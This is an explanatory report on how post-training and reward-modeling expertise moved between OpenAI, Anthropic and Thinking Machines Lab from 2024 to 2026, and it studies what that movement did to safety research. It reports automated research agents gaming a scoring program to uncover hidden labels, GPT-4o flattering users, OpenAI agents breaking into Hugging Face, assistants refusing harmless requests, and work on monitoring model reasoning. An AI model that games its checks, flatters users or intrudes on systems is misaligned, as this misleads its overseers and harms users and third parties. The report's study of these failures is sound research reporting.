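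Critics say the founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 that showed other companies the value of scale, then left to compete in the race that followed. They argue that safety was at best a partial motive for scaling, and that RLHF added to the problem by turning raw models into products. The companies' own papers give this view some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size, and Bai and colleagues expected models trained this way to be easier to deploy. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their findings about scale could help others build more capable AI "without regard for safety", but thought the work was still worthwhile because making AI systems safer requires understanding how and why those systems work.

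The later results only partly support Amodei's explanation. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was less than twice the size of the model that had learned to copy sentences in 2019, yet people preferred it to GPT-3. By that measure, RLHF did not need an enormous model to be useful. In Anthropic's experiments, however, small models became worse at other tasks when trained to be helpful and harmless, and only those with 13 billion parameters or more improved.

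## Where OpenAI's safety researchers went, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI kept most of the people who built InstructGPT, but it lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Several were on the Superalignment team, which the company had formed in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had and set a goal of solving this problem within four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike discussed the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

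The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and distributed its work across the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and that they were willing to delay releases if necessary (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Lazzaro wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024) that the team never received the resources OpenAI had promised.

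### Which departures involved people who trained models

OpenAI closed or broke up other safety teams over the next two years, but most of them did work of a different kind.

| Team | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on training and supervising models | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on policy and on preparing for advanced AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned |
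| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | It lost two heads in under a year, and by April 2025 several teams shared its work |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting safe and trustworthy AI development | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and reassigned its six or seven members |

Some of these changes moved people within OpenAI. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, moved to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024, where OpenAI said he would still do safety work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team because he wanted to write code again. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that OpenAI had by then put all its safety governance under a single committee.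 Its leaders served one-year terms, a rotation that a spokesperson said would balance continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* said the Mission Alignment members were doing similar work in their new places. Such reorganizations can disrupt a team's routines even when nobody leaves the company.

Of those who left, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe had worked on policy and Daniel Kokotajlo on forecasting and governance. Their departures are good evidence of how much confidence they had in OpenAI but have very little bearing on reward modeling. The researchers whom Fortune (2024) named that August are more relevant: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeff Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. Wu was a primary author of InstructGPT. Burda, Schulman, Leike and Sutskever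 co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which is about reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. By August 2024, OpenAI had lost four of that paper's ten authors.

The Superalignment team's first paper, published in December 2023, had twelve authors. At least seven of them left OpenAI within the next nine months.

| Author | What happened next |
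|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left by August 2024; later at Anthropic |
| Pavel Izmailov | Left by May 2024; later listed work on supervising advanced models at Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left in May 2024 and co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Left by May 2024; later founded an investment fund |
| Collin Burns, Jeff Wu | Left by August 2024 |
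| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar | Not among the departures that the press named in 2024 |

At least three of the twelve therefore went to the same competitor after working together on a specific question, which makes that question a good one to follow.

### Weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI

If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, human judges may not be able to tell whether the code is good, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn their mistakes. Nobody can yet run an experiment with a superhuman model, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

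They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labeled new examples, making many errors, and they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

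The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of that model trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would score 0.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what a user asked for, and the weak labels only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

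| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% with an improved method |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's data | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The improved method for language questions added a term to the loss that rewarded the student model for confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For chess, it helped to increase model size in small steps, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. The stepwise approach did not improve reward modeling, and OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that the confidence method did not work on ChatGPT preference data either.

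The low score on preferences was the result most directly relevant to RLHF. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct labels, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also warned that their setup might make the problem look too easy, since the large models' training data included plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks.

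OpenAI published code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. A competent researcher elsewhere could therefore repeat much of the work with any pair of models and public data. OpenAI kept the ChatGPT preference data private, so anyone who left the company lost access to the test on which the method had done worst.

Publication did spread the idea. In May 2024, the month Leike resigned, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offered a mathematical explanation of how a strong "student" model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it. It argues that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its "misfit", or how much it disagrees with its supervisor after training, and notes that OpenAI's experiments had found the same pattern.

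### The same question at Anthropic

When Leike joined Anthropic, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight (ways to help people supervise AI on tasks they find hard to judge) and automated alignment research. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one.

Anthropic's later research covered all of these topics. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, removes the supervisor used in the OpenAI experiments. The model generates its own labels, and an algorithm searches for a coherent set. In three tests, including a reward-modeling task, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The researchers then built a reward model without human labels and used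 it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that combined weak-to-strong supervision with the old Superalignment plan for an automated researcher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes how Wen, Qiu and three colleagues, including Kirchner and Leike, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor and the student were Chinese open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task for these two models was to predict preferences between chatbot answers, as a reward model does.

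Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took about 800 hours of combined work and cost roughly $18,000. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings on a shared forum. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made their results worse, but starting each agent from a different broad suggestion helped, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

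The agents' methods worked less well on problems other than the one they were developed on. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, still about double the best human-tuned result for coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data and production software. This raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

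Some agents also cheated. They could submit unlimited predictions to a scoring program, so an agent could discover a hidden label by changing one answer and seeing whether its score rose. On coding questions, agents ran the code instead of using the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they disqualified the entries they caught.

A further experiment, in August 2026, came closer to everyday post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, such as flattery, deception and leaking private information. Each attempt had up to about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for flattery and 96% for exploiting a flawed reward, with the other behaviors in between. The methods also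 carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same tests. Their ideas did worse than the agents' best methods, and starting from a human idea did not help the agents. The conditions favored the agents, though, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each problem. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

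Anthropic clearly gained a research program from OpenAI, including the question, the measure and at least three of the people. It is harder to show that it also gained skills it could not have learned by reading. The 2023 paper and its code were public, and Wen, Qiu and Chen, who were lead authors on the 2026 experiments, had not worked on the original. As with Anthropic's first assistant, newcomers did much of the detailed work. Leike and Kirchner may have contributed mostly by knowing which question deserved years of effort.

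The 2026 results also suggest that such experience could become less valuable. Much of the skill in post-training is knowing which settings to try, and Chen and colleagues' agent, which costs about $4 an hour, can try a great many. This works only where the score can be trusted. People still had to build the tests and notice the cheating, and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a recipe can depend heavily on the models and data it was developed for.

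### Rule-based rewards and Andrea Vallone

The Superalignment team worked on a future problem, while rule-based rewards address how chatbots should respond today to requests that might be dangerous. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's difficulties using human comparisons for this. When the instructions were vague, labelers fell back on their own assumptions. For example, when ranking answers about self-harm, some favored those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Each policy change could also mean paying for new labels.

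The OpenAI researchers' alternative starts with a written policy that says which requests are unsafe and what a good response to each kind looks like. They break the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

total reward = ordinary reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

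where each φ (phi) is a number that describes the answer, usually one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the researchers have a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that does what the user asked. The weights are adjusted to make this quantity small for every pair in which A is better than B:

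loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of B − total reward of A)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In an invented example with two refusals of a dangerous request, the weights are 0.5 for an apology, 1.0 for a clear refusal and −1.5 for judgmental language.

| | Ordinary score | Apology | Refusal | Judgmental | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief and polite | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
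| B: a lecture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The ordinary reward model scores the lecture slightly higher than the polite refusal, which gives a loss of 1.3. With the rules added, the polite refusal scores 1.3 higher than the lecture and the loss is zero. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves and adjusted the grader's instructions by hand until its grades agreed with their labels. The grader's average accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest.

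They compared three assistants of roughly GPT-4's size. The first had no special safety data, the second learned from human safety comparisons, and the third learned from the rules. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
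| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is an average that drops sharply if either of its two parts is low. The human comparisons scored worse on F1 than no safety data, because the assistant refused so many harmless requests. But F1 gives equal weight to a needless refusal and a dangerous answer. A company that cared much more about dangerous answers might still choose the second assistant, which gave none.

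Mu and colleagues also published the kind of mistake that companies usually keep internal. Their first assistant trained on human comparisons refused every harmless request in the test set. They traced this to the data, which had too few examples of labelers giving low ratings to refusals of safe requests, even though the instructions had asked for varied answers. Anyone who reads the paper can now look for this problem. OpenAI also released the code, the grader's instructions and sample data.

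How to write a good policy is outside the paper's stated scope. That subject was closer to the specialty of Andrea Vallone, one of the ten authors. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar, not Vallone, share the lead credit for the paper. Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models during her three years there. In her last year, she led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress.

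Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026 and reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Anthropic already knew how to score answers against written principles. Its Constitutional AI had done something similar since 2022, and Mu and colleagues built on it and on the rules in DeepMind's Sparrow. Vallone is more likely to have brought judgment about hard cases, such as when sympathy for a distressed user starts to encourage dependence. A policy document can record what its writers decided about such cases, but not always how they decided or which alternatives they tried first.

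OpenAI kept the policies, the software, the labelers who knew the policies and most of the paper's authors, though Schulman and Lilian Weng had left in 2024. When OpenAI announced rule-based rewards in July 2024, it said that it had used them since GPT-4 and planned to keep using them. It is unclear whether its 2026 models still do. A successor would not need Vallone's help to refit the weights, but might find it harder to change the policy itself without her.

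OpenAI also hired from Anthropic. In February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety there, would be OpenAI's new head of preparedness. OpenAI had advertised the job in December with base pay of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). The job is to prepare for the risks of powerful models and see that OpenAI deploys them safely. Scandinaro may well have brought knowledge of how Anthropic tests its models, but his appointment is not evidence that he brought knowledge of reward modeling.

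### What OpenAI could still do afterwards

The publication record shows no obvious collapse in OpenAI's safety research after the departures, which suggests that the people who left were not the only ones with the knowledge. In October 2026 the company pointed to the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, tests it had released to the public and a series of posts on its alignment blog. All of these concern monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehavior from a model's actions and written reasoning. Baker and Gao, two of the weak-to-strong authors who stayed, were still publishing OpenAI research on this subject in March 2025.

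A list of publications is a poor measure of skill, partly because papers can appear long after their authors have left a company. ML Anthology's entry *Leike, Jan* lists *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the inner workings of language models, under a 2025 conference. Sutskever, Leike and Wu, three of its authors, had all left OpenAI by August 2024. The rule-based rewards paper also appeared at a conference after Schulman had left.

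The record also cannot show research that was never done. OpenAI kept working on safety, but the Superalignment team's four-year plan ended with the team, and two former members now pursue a version of it at Anthropic. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that the work might have slowed even if everyone had stayed. OpenAI's own choices may have contributed as much to the program's end as the loss of skill did.

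In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is impossible to tell whether the Superalignment team would have prevented the attack, because containing agents takes computer security as well as good training, and these agents were far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2024.

### What leavers may say, and the dismissals of October 2026

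Testimony from the people who left would be the most direct evidence, but OpenAI's contracts restricted what they could say. In May 2024 the public learned that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and the company soon released most former employees from the promise.

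People who left quietly before then may have been content, or they may have been protecting a large part of their savings, so their silence is not evidence that their departures did little harm. Former staff still had ordinary duties of confidentiality after the release. A researcher could now complain that a team had lacked computing power, but could not describe the data mix of an unreleased model or say which experiments stopped working after a colleague left. As a result, former staff have said much more about why they left than about the skills they took with them.

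In a June 2024 open letter, former OpenAI researchers objected to these limits and asked AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence critics. Several people then working at OpenAI signed it anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

What safety researchers may tell outsiders became an issue again in the fall of 2026. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, which had let the nonprofit evaluator examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped investigate the attack and worked on keeping models monitorable. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety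 work can catch up.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Its research leaders denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They gave no details of the violations, saying they generally kept employment matters private.

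The three dispute this. Korbak said a manager told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and, by implication, of leaking company secrets, which he denies. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

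Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. According to her account, reported by Financial Express, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

In a joint letter, the three also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. They also said that the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had believed he was following those rules. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

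Even so, the dispute shows why safety knowledge is hard to keep secret. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, an outside evaluator needs to know about it, and so would a competitor trying to work out how OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Contracts let a company decide what outsiders see, while individual researchers have more say over what they share in informal conversation, which is largely how Collins's laser-builders learned. If researchers become more cautious about such conversation, as the three predicted, job moves may become a relatively more important way for this knowledge to spread.

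News coverage of the dismissals does not name a new employer for any of the three. A competitor that hired them would gain expertise in investigating misbehaving agents and monitoring a model's reasoning. These skills are somewhat different from those needed to train a reward model.

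## Changes of post-training leadership at OpenAI, and Thinking Machines Lab

Four people who had led OpenAI's post-training left the company between August 2024 and March 2026. Their work was closer to reward modeling than most of what the safety teams did, because the post-training team builds the reward signals for the models OpenAI sells. Two of the four helped found a startup, Thinking Machines Lab, and one of those two returned to OpenAI within a year.

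### Four leaders in nineteen months

John Schulman had worked only at OpenAI since finishing his doctorate in 2016, and by 2024 he co-led its post-training team. He left for Anthropic that August. NBC Bay Area reported that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he had no complaint about OpenAI's support for alignment research. In his farewell message, which Wccftech quoted, he described post-training as "in good hands", with "a deep bench of amazing talent".

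Barret Zoph, the head of post-training, announced his departure seven weeks later, on the same day as Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer. The Information wrote that OpenAI's technical bench looked "quite different than it did a year ago". Altman immediately filled one of the gaps by making Mark Chen senior vice president of research, Tong reported for Reuters.

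Liam Fedus, who had helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, took over Zoph's job. McKay noted in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* that Metz, another senior researcher, was leaving OpenAI at the same time. Fedus held the job for about half a year. In March 2025 he left to start a company that applies AI to materials science, and OpenAI agreed to invest in it, according to McKay's *OpenAI's Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup*.

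Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, led post-training after Fedus. He joined Anthropic in March 2026 as an ordinary member of its technical staff. In the statement printed in exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he said he wanted to "get back into the weeds in RL research" and thought his team could succeed without him.

By 2026 OpenAI had divided post-training work among several groups. Yann Dubois co-led one, Post-training Frontiers, according to *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (The Transcript Desk). OpenAI's job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes another team, which decides what the company's agents should be able to do and builds the "training signal" that teaches them to do it.

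| Leader | Left OpenAI | Went to | OpenAI releases soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Anthropic | o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 |
| Barret Zoph | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | The full o1 in December 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |
| Liam Fedus | March 2025 | His own materials-science company | GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 |
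| Max Schwarzer | March 2026 | Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026 |

### Evidence from the release schedule

OpenAI kept releasing competitive models throughout. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine models from American and Chinese companies as of July 2026, four months after Schwarzer left. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, at 89.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came second at 84.6%. OpenAI's record fits better with the essential knowledge being spread across a team and its systems than with any one leader holding it. If one leader had held it, OpenAI should have struggled at some point in those two years.

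The record would look much the same, though, if individuals held most of the knowledge, because the first models released after each departure were partly the work of the person who had just left. OpenAI released o1-preview five weeks after Schulman announced his departure, and GPT-4.1 and o3 about a month after Fedus announced his.

OpenAI also had experienced people ready to take over. Fedus had worked on reasoning models before his promotion. Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher, worked on GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, according to Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*. Three of the four departures happened during that period. The company could also recruit from outside, and both Fedus and Schwarzer had come from Google.

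Schulman and Schwarzer both said they wanted to return to technical work, so other people were presumably running many of the experiments by the time they left. This suggests another reason for caution. Their departures took away a leader's judgment about what to try and when a model was ready, but the engineers who knew the details of the software may all have stayed.

Finally, outsiders see only the models that OpenAI releases, so they can't tell whether a former leader would have produced a better one, or the same one two months sooner. Public tests also favor tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. They are much less sensitive to a chatbot's manner, which depends heavily on the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with a fault in its manner.

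### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI began releasing an updated version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

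OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2 and described how the company updates its models. After instruction tuning, its staff use reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signals they choose and the weight they give each one determine how the model behaves.

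The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Memory also increased flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

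Changes to a reward can each pass a separate test but fail when combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.2 in favor of flattery. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.3. With all three, it trails by 0.1, and reinforcement learning begins to make flattery more likely. Testing each change separately would miss this unless someone also measured how much the honest answer's lead had shrunk.

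OpenAI tested the combined model before release as well, and none of its checks stopped the launch.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial relied on measures such as thumbs and usage, which did not show the problem |
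| Safety tests | OpenAI reported no warning from them | They dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model at length | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off | They did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval |

OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said it would also give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

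This failure might seem connected to the departures. Fedus had left about five weeks earlier. Schulman, who had left the previous August, had questioned whether people who write prompts should judge the answers to them, as users do when they give a thumbs-up.

However, OpenAI did not mention staffing in either of its explanations, and the details point to a different cause. People at the company had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some testers had noticed that something was wrong. The remaining staff evidently had much of the relevant knowledge, but the company's routines gave it too little influence over the decision.

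OpenAI does not suggest that it ever dropped a release test for flattery, so it probably lacked one under the earlier leaders too. A more experienced head of post-training might still have taken the testers' unease more seriously and delayed the launch, but nothing OpenAI has published settles this. The company found a plausible cause within about a week, which suggests that it could still diagnose a faulty reward.

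### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, five months after leaving OpenAI. Contrary Research counted roughly 30 early recruits from leading laboratories, 20 of them from OpenAI. Her five co-founders were Schulman, Zoph, Metz, Andrew Tulloch and Lilian Weng, a former vice president for safety research at OpenAI. The company therefore had two former leaders of OpenAI's post-training and many people who had worked with them. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing a product.

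Schulman had spent only about half a year at Anthropic. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (June 2026) listed him as Thinking Machines' chief scientist. He is one of very few people who have worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither Anthropic nor Thinking Machines has said publicly what knowledge he brought with him.

Openness was one of Thinking Machines Lab's stated aims. Murati told an interviewer that involving many people in AI means sharing both knowledge and tools. The company's first product, a service called Tinker, put part of that into practice.

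### How Tinker works

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service lets customers fine-tune (train further) openly available language models without owning the chips needed. The company introduced it on October 1, 2025, about eight months after its own launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Only a limited group of researchers and developers had access at first. In December the company opened the service to everyone and added larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

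The customer writes a training program on an ordinary computer, and Tinker carries out the heavy calculations on its own machines. The program relies on a handful of commands, which the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains. One round of reinforcement learning could go like this:

1. The customer's program calls `sample`, and the model writes several answers to each prompt.
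2. The customer scores the answers with a reward model, a rubric or an automatic check.
3. The program calls `forward_backward`, which calculates how to change the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.
4. It calls `optim_step`, which makes the change.
5. From time to time it calls `save_state`, so that the customer can return to an earlier version if the training goes wrong.

Tinker keeps this affordable with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

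W′ = W + B × A

For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, training adjusts only 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. Many customers can then share one copy of the original model, each with a small set of additions. Thinking Machines Lab says it chose LoRA so that several training runs could use the same pool of machines.

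The company also released the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of working versions of common post-training methods. It explained in its launch announcement that even with the right commands, "achieving good results requires getting many details right."

| Part of the work | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Dividing a large model among many chips and recovering when one fails | Tinker |
| Correct code for standard training methods | The Cookbook |
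| The size of each training step, the number of examples in it and when to test the model | The customer, who can start from the Cookbook's examples |
| Prompts, preference data and the reward model or other scoring method | The customer |
| Noticing that the model is exploiting its reward | The customer |

Tinker thus provides much of the engineering as software and leaves most of the reward modeling to the customer. The engineering is valuable, since a team without it may never finish a large training run. But Tinker contributes nothing to step 2 of the five above, where the customer decides which answers deserve a high score.

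The first users hardly needed help with that step. They included a Princeton group that trained models to prove theorems, chemists at Stanford, a Berkeley team that specialized in reinforcement learning, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Tinker made up for their shortage of machines and engineers. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether it would turn someone with no experience into a good post-trainer.

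In a small demonstration in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab asked its model, Inkling, to fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training program, ran it on Tinker and evaluated the result in about 27 minutes. The scoring rule gave 10 points to any answer without an "e" and zero to any other, so an empty answer or nonsense without an "e" would also have earned full marks. This loophole was harmless in a demonstration, but in a product someone would have to notice it before the model learned to exploit it.

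### Inkling and the founders' skill

Thinking Machines took longer to produce a model of its own. It published research on training methods and previewed a system for live conversation in speech, text and video. It then released Inkling on July 15, 2026, 17 months after Murati announced the company. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time, and anyone may download it. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) notes that a smaller version followed.

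Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training with answers written by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also pointed this out. Schulman had observed in 2024 that smaller companies trained on other models' outputs to get started, and his own company did the same two years later. The founders knew how OpenAI had trained its assistants but had no right to its data or models, so they used Kimi's answers in place of the first round of examples.

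That first stage used only a small part of the computing power. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks in mathematics, programming and other fields. Scores on a set of reasoning tests rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, which means that each doubling brought about the same gain. The company also charged the model for every token it wrote, and varied the price:

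reward = score for the answer − price per token × number of tokens

If the penalty were 0.0001 per token, for example, writing 2,000 extra tokens would be worthwhile only if it raised the score by more than 0.2. The company taught Inkling to think for longer or shorter periods on request by training it with different penalties, each paired with a different instruction.

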